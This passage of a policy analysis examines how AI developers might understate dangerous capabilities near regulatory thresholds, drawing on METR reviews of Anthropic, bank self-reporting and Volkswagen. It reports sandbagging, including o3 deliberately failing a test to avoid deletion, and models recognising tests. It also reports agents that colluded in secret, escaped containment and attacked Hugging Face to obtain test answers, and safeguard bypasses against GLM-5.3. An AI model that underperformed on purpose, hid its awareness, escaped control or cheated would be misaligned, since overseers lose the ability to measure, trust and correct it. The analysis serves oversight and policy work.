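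Hacking tests leave the most room for understatement because performance depends on the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, which AISI tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the budget and did not plateau. In an exercise that would take a human expert 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

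Newer models generally gain more from a large testing budget than older ones do, so a company that keeps the same modest budget from year to year will understate each new model's capabilities by more than the last. This requires no change of policy and no bad intent, and the company can even defend the fixed budget as the only fair way to compare models. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

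### One model on both sides of a threshold

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours when allowed 50 million.

Suppose a regulator sets the capability threshold at two hours. The horizon grew sixfold while the budget grew twentyfold, so if growth was smooth, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about half. The model would then have a horizon of about 90 minutes at 10 million tokens and about 140 minutes at 20 million, crossing the threshold at roughly 16 million. A developer that tested with 10 million tokens would report that its model was below the threshold. If it tested with 20 million, it would have to report a crossing, and under a scale-wide halt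 A, B and C would all stop.

Both reports would be accurate, but not equally useful. The threshold exists because of what attackers might do, and a criminal group trying to break into a network would hardly be deterred by paying $60 per attempt. So a cap of 10 million tokens makes sense only for comparing models. AISI recommends that testers report a curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

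### What a failed test proves

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that B's model has a dangerous ability. If the model has it, a light test would bring it out 40% of the time and a thorough test 95% of the time. If the model fails the light test, the chance that it has the ability falls only to about 38%, but if it fails the thorough test, the chance falls to about 5%. A reader who doesn't know how good the test was therefore learns little from a report that the model failed.

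Even a thorough test can mislead if the stand-in task is badly chosen. Failing the task rules out the real danger only if anyone who could do the dangerous thing could also do the task. Specialists can sometimes make that case for human misuse, if they understand the possible attacks as well as an attacker would. The case is much harder to make for an AI system acting by itself, because the system might succeed by a route that no human would take and the test did not cover.

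*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when testers can treat their best result as an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse by people, this depends on whether the testers have more skill and labour than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches all lone terrorists combined, but not the whole field of machine-learning research, which would keep improving a model once anyone could download it. The limit can therefore go out of date, and developers have to test again as methods improve.

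Redwood Research considers two ways to test a model that might hold back for reasons of its own. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with requests. This works if that training has also removed any other reason the model had for holding back, such as a reluctance to do harm. Or testers can train the model on the dangerous task itself and see how far it improves. For the result to be an upper limit on the model's ability, any holding back must also occur during the training and lower the model's score there, and the training must be good enough to remove it.

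Redwood Research worries that training a model before testing it could fail in ordinary ways. Testers may have only ten suitable tasks, five for training and five for testing, and the one that matters most might appear only in the second group. People may also be poor teachers. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training a model to copy people might make it worse. Redwood Research calls this "a messy empirical question", and a developer that reports a failed test in good faith may still be wrong about what its model can do.

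### Choosing tests, reading thresholds and wording the verdict

A developer can put great effort into tests that miss the ability in question, then report several low scores that have little to do with the threshold. For example, it might report results on written questions about computer security when the threshold concerns breaking into networks. Companies have decent reasons for such choices, since realistic tests are slow and expensive to build and older ones allow comparison with earlier models. Outsiders can ask for a list of the tests the company considered, with the date and reason for each rejection. It is normal to drop a test before anyone has run it, but not after a high score. Giving the test to human experts who certainly have the ability also helps, because if they fail too, the model's failure means very little.

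Thresholds also leave room for interpretation. Suppose a company's threshold is that a model "can carry out" two-hour hacking tasks, and its new model succeeds at 60% of them. The model has crossed the threshold if "can" means half the time, but not if it means 80% of the time, and AISI has used both levels to define a time horizon. A company that chose the 80% reading would report that the model falls short of the threshold, perhaps without mentioning the other reading. It may sincerely believe that 60% is too unreliable to be dangerous, and a very broad reading would include harmless models. Its sincerity is easier to believe if it wrote the definition down before testing and used it for earlier models, when the choice had no consequences.

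Summarising an uncertain result as "below" usually takes more intent, because someone has already seen the result. Suppose the threshold is 20 solved tasks out of 40 and the model solves 17. With so few tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 23, so the test cannot show which side of the threshold the model is on. An honest summary would be "cannot rule out a crossing". Reporting only "below the threshold" leaves out that uncertainty.

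There may be sound reasons for the shorter verdict. Managers need a decision, and specialists may judge that a model this good at the test would still fail in the real world, but they should write down that judgement. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why they took their results as evidence of safety, though the results often looked strong. The companies also shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly they had underestimated their models. A regulator can learn more from the drafts, any objections by the people who ran the tests, and any rule the company had adopted for close results.

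### Sandbagging by developers

With deliberate sandbagging, the report may look better than an honest one. The low score comes from the model itself, so the report can describe a large budget, skilled testers and well-chosen tasks. Volkswagen similarly fitted its diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

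*AI Sandbagging* reports that people can make a model do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while it performs normally on harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, although further training recovered the hidden performance.

A low score on dangerous tasks may simply mean that the company made the model safer. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a model does well on chemistry homework but can't help with nerve agents. Taylor and colleagues point out, however, that a shallow effort to remove an ability may accidentally teach the model to hide it. The company would then report a low score that it wrongly believed. To distinguish these cases from fraud, a regulator would need the company's training records and the instructions that staff received. A company that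 meant to remove an ability would presumably also have checked whether a little more training brought it back.

### Models that underperform on their own

A model can also sandbag without anyone at the company arranging it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The researchers planted the motive, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Still, Redwood Research's earlier view that models could barely manage such reasoning now looks out of date.

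A model can underperform selectively on tests only if it recognises them, and models are getting better at this. In AISI's testing, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will fail it on purpose, but testers who rely on a model's written reasoning to see what it has noticed will learn less than they used to. O'Brien adds that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested them, which would give a badly behaved model another way to interfere.

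If a model sandbagged on its own, the developer's report would look the same as if the company had arranged it, and the training records would show no sign of a plan. The model's reasoning during the test is better evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if people can read it, and O'Brien warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning nobody can follow.

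A developer facing a halt has little reason to commission a review that could reveal its model is holding back on tests, because the developer keeps training if nobody notices.

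## Evidence that self-reports bend near a threshold

In 2026 Anthropic let METR compare some of its published claims about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research with nonpublic evidence. METR's reviews make this probably the best-documented case of a frontier developer reporting on itself near a capability threshold.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. A model could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of progress could double, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old pace. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that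 AI accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to produce still more acceleration. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Meeting it commits Anthropic to plans for closer monitoring, stronger security and more testing, but does not stop any training.

### The February report and its survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. It gave no figure for the pace of progress. Much of its case rested on a survey of staff about their use of the model.

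METR reviewed the argument in May and thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools.

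METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An error like this makes the model look safer, but probably only slightly. If 15 people answer a question and all say no, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would say yes is about 18%. Wrongly adding a sixteenth "no" lowers that limit to about 17%.

A gap in the reasoning mattered more. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could take over research completely, but METR objected that AI might greatly speed up research long before that.

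METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but a regulator with only the original report would have had little reason to believe it.

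### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold before its next disputed report. In April it clarified its definition of doubling after readers said the language was unclear, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated research threshold among the changes since the previous risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that longer and more specific definitions had replaced simpler ones. The version of the policy in force had taken effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's cutoff date for covering Anthropic's models.

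In the public version, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though according to SiliconANGLE the company also said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was more candid about how close the call was. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, measures that should move before benchmark scores do. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

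The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the figure was. If the estimate has a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 46% for a central estimate of 1.97 and about 5% for one of 1.5. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes both cases, though a regulator would surely want to treat them differently. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would bring the 46% down somewhat.

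In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR did not find that Anthropic had wrongly denied a crossing. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

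Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the faster progress of 2025, though it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could therefore reasonably have denied meeting the threshold if it thought AI had contributed too little.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

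Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals that a tester can grade, and progress on them may be a weaker guide to open-ended work. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The figures below all compare recent progress with an earlier pace, but they come from different kinds of evidence.

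| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| The benchmark index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising) |

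METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone. The unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than it did from the public models.

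METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

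### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to go public, and its filings with the US securities regulator show with unusual precision how its position changed. Zinner compared three versions.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

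The next day, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold after all. According to the explanation Zinner quotes, the company based the decision on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on current models' results. Anthropic also removed an earlier sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

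The two November statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the whole company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it "observes or expects", which is reasonable because benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how large an acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

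Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Between 15 July, when METR already thought a crossing was plausible, and 10 November, 118 days passed. That delay had little effect under a policy without a halt. If the crossing really had happened by July, the same delay under a scale-wide halt could have meant almost four more months of training at every developer.

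### Incentive, uncertainty or wording

Companies usually have some reason to avoid announcing that they have met a danger threshold. For Anthropic, an announcement could have alarmed customers or invited regulation, and it would have brought more work under the company's own policy. The February miscount, the August phrase and the late recognition of past acceleration all understated capability or speed. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go this way one time in eight. That is weak evidence of bias, particularly since a reviewer checking a safety report looks hardest for errors that make a model seem safer.

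The incentive was also much smaller than in the earlier example, where developer B stood to save hundreds of millions of dollars by avoiding a halt. Anthropic's threshold would not have stopped its training. Amodei had also publicly warned in September that AI was speeding up its own development, which would be strange if the company were hiding it. Outsiders know that the two versions differed only because Anthropic gave METR the private report and access to its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself), praised the company for allowing the investigation.

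Real uncertainty explains a great deal. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and its team was not unanimous. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in a later report on a smaller model. The estimate reached about 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models. The speed-up was changing quickly while people tried to measure it.

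Wording explains part of the rest, because whether the pace has doubled depends on what a company counts as the old pace. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which is double a baseline of 14.5 points a year but only about 1.5 times a baseline of 19. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace both with what the company would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. The second comparison sets a higher bar if the company once had an unusually good year.

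Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how much of the speedup must come from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic would fall short if the threshold required AI alone to double the pace. The same evidence is enough under the current policy, which requires the overall pace to double with AI as a substantial cause.

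Uncertainty and wording together seem enough to explain most of what happened, and no public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. But incentives can affect a report even when nobody intends to mislead. When an estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, someone has to choose between "less than two" and "about two", and the wording that causes less trouble will often feel more careful to them.

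Competing incentives may also have shaped the securities filing. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all, and investors can sue over misleading statements. METR's study had appeared five days before the company changed its position. The risk of lawsuits, METR's study, new internal results or a mixture of the three could have prompted the change.

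### Disputes at other companies

OpenAI had a comparable dispute over how to read its own rules. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as reaching the "High" level for hacking under its safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by omitting safeguards that the policy required at this level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the policy's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had openly reported the model's hacking ability, so the dispute was about the second condition.

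Other well-known disputes have mostly been about missing or late reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety results about three weeks later. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, it said it was meeting its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report the following month. Outsiders can't check results that a company hasn't published, but a late report does not show that the company understated anything.

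Meta had no halt to fear and was tempted to make its model look stronger rather than weaker. In April 2025 it put a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard, where that version ranked higher than the released one later did. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions and denied training the models on test questions.

The best-known dispute over a Chinese developer's figures concerned the cost of DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, and many commentators took this as the cost of building the model. DeepSeek had stated in the same paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so the misunderstanding was largely the readers' fault. A regulator who relied on reported training compute would also need to know what the number included.

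Two cases count against a general suspicion that developers understate their models' capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed a threshold. Both companies acted on the more alarming interpretation of an uncertain result. But doing so required only extra safeguards, and both could keep selling the models and training new ones.

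### Banks that measured their own trading risk

Financial regulators have more experience with self-reporting, and economists have tested statistically whether incentives distort the reports. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for trading. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money by reporting less risk, which lowers the capital it needs.

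The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that estimates its value-at-risk accurately should average about 0.6 exceptions a quarter, or two or three a year. A bank that persistently has more is reporting too little risk.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared large banks' capital in one quarter with their exceptions in the next. An exception is a day when a bank's losses exceed its own risk estimate. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had about 1.3 more exceptions in the following quarter, roughly triple the average. Banks' risk reports were less accurate when they had more to gain from saving capital.

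A fall in capital might coincide with volatile markets, in which even honest banks can underestimate their risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng therefore also used a threshold in the international rules where the gain from underreporting changes abruptly. The results again pointed to a causal link. Underreporting was also more frequent at banks with larger trading businesses and in periods of stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate reports.

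The rules do penalize inaccuracy. In simplified form, a bank's required capital is three times its reported value-at-risk, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions over the past 250 trading days. It reaches 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.75 at eight and 4 at ten. Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million at first. But if its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the required capital back to $300 million.

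The penalty cancels the saving in this example, but only after about a year. A bank that is short of capital now might well accept that. An AI developer could value the delay even more, since a few extra months of training while a rival makes no progress might be its main goal.

### Loans that banks graded themselves

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied how German banks graded the risk of business loans. Rules introduced in 2007 let banks use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Banks with lower estimates needed less capital. The alternative was a standard approach, in which regulators set the capital requirement.

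Banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time, so during the transition some loans came under the banks' own models while similar loans still came under the standard approach. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could therefore compare the two groups under the same economic conditions. This matters because the financial crisis began soon afterwards and might otherwise explain why borrowers defaulted more than predicted.

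The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. For example, if a bank predicted that 1.5% of a group of borrowers would default, about 2% to 2.5% did. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet the banks held less capital against them.

Banks also charged higher interest on these loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig took this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk and had priced it in, but left it out of their estimates for the regulator. In the 2022 *Journal of Finance* version, the researchers reported that banks that gained more from understating the risk understated it more.

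Large banks cut their capital requirements and expanded their lending, partly by taking business from smaller banks that stayed with the standard approach. Developer C could lose out to B in a similar way if B's understated scores exempted B from a halt.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen went further, fitting about 11 million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015 after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

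The bank studies are a better guide to what most AI developers might do, because a bank could understate its risk through choices that each looked defensible. The Volkswagen case better shows how outsiders can catch outright fraud. The researchers could measure the cars' emissions in normal use, so they did not need the software or a confession.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Banks and AI developers both know more than their regulators, choose many of the details of their own measurements, and lose out when the result is too high. The bank evidence suggests that understatement grows with the gain, even when supervisors are watching and have approved the method. Avoiding a halt would be a much larger gain than those from understating under Anthropic's 2026 threshold, so the mild wording dispute in August is probably a poor guide to how developers would behave when a halt is at stake.

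Looking risky rarely helps a bank, but an AI company has customers to impress and safety staff who worry about the technology. These pressures could offset some of the tendency to understate that economists found at banks.

The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is how quickly a false report can be exposed. Each trading day tests a bank's estimate, and thousands of loans eventually either default or don't. A developer that says its model cannot help build a pathogen might never face a comparable test short of a disaster. Prices could help reveal understatement, as they did with the German loans. If a company tells a regulator that its model is mediocre at research but gives it a large share of the company's own research work, the second fact deserves more weight.

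Statistics will also be harder to use. Suppose an honest developer's results near a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side. Ten in a row just below it would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, so they would be strong grounds for suspicion. But a company might train only a few leading models a year, and most of their results will not be near any threshold. A regulator could wait several years for ten close results from one developer.

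## Arguing that a rival's result does not apply

A developer may not need to misreport its own model if it can argue that a rival's result does not apply to that model. After A's crossing, B can tell the regulator, a court or the press that its model is too different from A's for the finding to carry over. This is safer for B than a false report because nobody can fine B for a bad argument unless B supports it with false facts, so p × F in the earlier inequality falls almost to zero. If escaping the halt is worth $1 billion to B and the argument has a one-in-five chance of winning an exemption, making it is worth $200 million, less the cost of lawyers and engineers.

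The commercial cost, R, depends on which argument B picks. Arguing that its model is worse than A's at hacking would embarrass B in front of customers. B loses nothing by saying that its safeguards are stronger or that A botched the test, and it might even boast about needing less compute. B will therefore tend to lead with the arguments that make it look good, even if they are not its best ones.

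The wording of a halt rule can also make the dispute easier for B to win. The similarity criteria that Alaga and Schuett suggested for Coordinated Pausing all concern how a company built its model, not what the model can do. B could show that its model differs from A's on every criterion even if it hacks just as well.

### Less compute, or different data and methods

The argument from compute is sound when the gap is large and the two companies' methods are about equally efficient. Suppose A used 10^27 operations and C used 10^26. If C's methods are no more efficient than A's, C's model is probably well behind. But if B used half as much compute as A and its methods are twice as efficient, the difference cancels out.

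Efficiency does vary a lot. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI to build a model that ranked third on a widely used index, behind only theirs. The compute used in the main training run is also a poorer guide to capability than it once was, because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply afterwards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

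B holds the compute records, and its cloud provider or data centre could confirm some of them. These records would show how much compute B used, but little about how well B used it. To judge that, a regulator needs test results for the ability in question, and if it has good ones, it hardly needs the argument about compute.

A difference in data or methods matters when the dangerous ability depends on particular data or a particular method. If A trained its model on detailed laboratory protocols and B removed such protocols from its training data, A's model crossing the biology threshold may well be weak evidence about B's. The argument is weaker for hacking, because training a model to write good software also teaches it much of what a hacker needs.

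A practical test is to give B's model a small amount of the training it lacks and see whether the ability appears. If it appears after two days' work, that is roughly how far apart the two models are. The test requires both B's model and knowledge of A's training methods, which A treats as trade secrets. Neither company has both, so only a regulator or an auditor with access to both companies could run it.

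### Strength in other fields

B can accept that its model is about as capable as A's overall but argue that the model is stronger in other fields, perhaps mathematics or medicine. This is often true. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some that look easier. B's model can therefore match A's overall and still be weak in the field where A's crossed the threshold.

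The best evidence is a direct comparison in that field, with the same tasks and the same effort to elicit capabilities. Anyone with access to a released model can run this comparison, but only B can arrange it for an unreleased model, which is usually what a halt on training is meant to stop.

This argument looks weaker than it sounds for the leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026 and scored equally on its hacking-only version. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

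### Stronger safeguards, or a faulty test

When B points to its safeguards, it more or less accepts that its model may have the dangerous ability but claims that nobody can use it. If the danger comes from customers, that is a good reason to let B keep selling the model. Safeguards differ between companies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other researchers could repeat the test, which makes this the easiest of B's arguments for an outsider to check.

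A developer's safeguards are a poor argument against a halt on training. Developers often reduce safeguards when they test a model internally, and someone who stole the model could remove them. The regulator would also need to know whether the safeguards would still work on the next, more capable model, and nobody can test that before the developer has trained it.

B can also say that A's test was faulty, as tests often are. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded four benchmarks that month and judged three of them flawed. A's model might have seen the answers during training or cheated, or the scoring might have been too generous. The evidence is in A's test records, which B cannot see. An independent team could settle most of these points by rerunning the test with new tasks.

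A fault in the test doesn't always mean that the model is safe. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Zhipu's model broke its instructions in one of Irregular's hacking evaluations and succeeded at multistage attacks in another. Discarding the first result would not invalidate the second.

If a halt applies to every developer at a given scale, the regulator may be the only party with a reason to defend the test, unless developer A is in the lead and wants the freeze.

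### Why a near rival and a distant follower sound alike

C, which is months behind, can honestly say that it used less compute, trained on different data and does worse at hacking. B, which is level with A, can make almost the same claims. With five arguments to choose from, B will usually find one that is at least partly true. If each argument had an independent 30% chance of seeming to fit a near rival, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

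Choosing which evidence to disclose helps B much more than it helps C. Suppose B's model is exactly as good at hacking as A's, and B has run ten tests that compare them. Chance and small differences in training move each result up or down by about 10 points. If B discloses only its three worst results, it will look about 11 points behind A. A company that really is 11 points behind and discloses all ten results will look the same.

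C gains little from this kind of selection, because its complete record would already support an exemption. C could try to set itself apart by disclosing everything, but that works only if the regulator knows how many tests each company ran. Otherwise, B could present its three results as the full set.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The clearest call for developers to treat one company's problem as their own came after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company had tens of thousands of AI agents working separately on a very difficult test. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and began to work together. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

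The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents broke out of the isolated systems meant to contain them and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. Some agents recognized what was happening and refused to take part. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

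Amodei argued against dismissing this as one company's failure. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon. OpenAI also had another incident that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before disclosing the breach, OpenAI described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

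Companies that build and test their models in similar ways can expect similar failures. Some of the flaws the agents used were in software that OpenAI got from another supplier, and other developers may well use the same products. A company also can't be sure that it hasn't already had a similar incident. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the early activity in late May, but nobody understood what it meant.

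B could still use several of the arguments above. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a particular training run, and B might not have trained its models that way. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions have, which could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. This difference would matter if B always kept such protections on. But if one agent in a hundred misbehaves without them, a company running 50,000 agents would still have about five misbehaving after a hundredfold reduction.

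B could also say that the test was faulty because many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. The score would then be worthless as a measure of the ability the test was designed to assess. But the cheating was more worrying evidence of what the models could do than a high score would have been, because it involved breaking into real systems.

Amodei was asking other companies to act as if the incident had happened to them, which would mean checking their own systems, improving their monitoring and spending more on safety. That makes sense even if there is only a modest chance that a company's models would behave like OpenAI's. Stopping its training would be a much bigger step and would need stronger evidence.

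### How far apart the developers are

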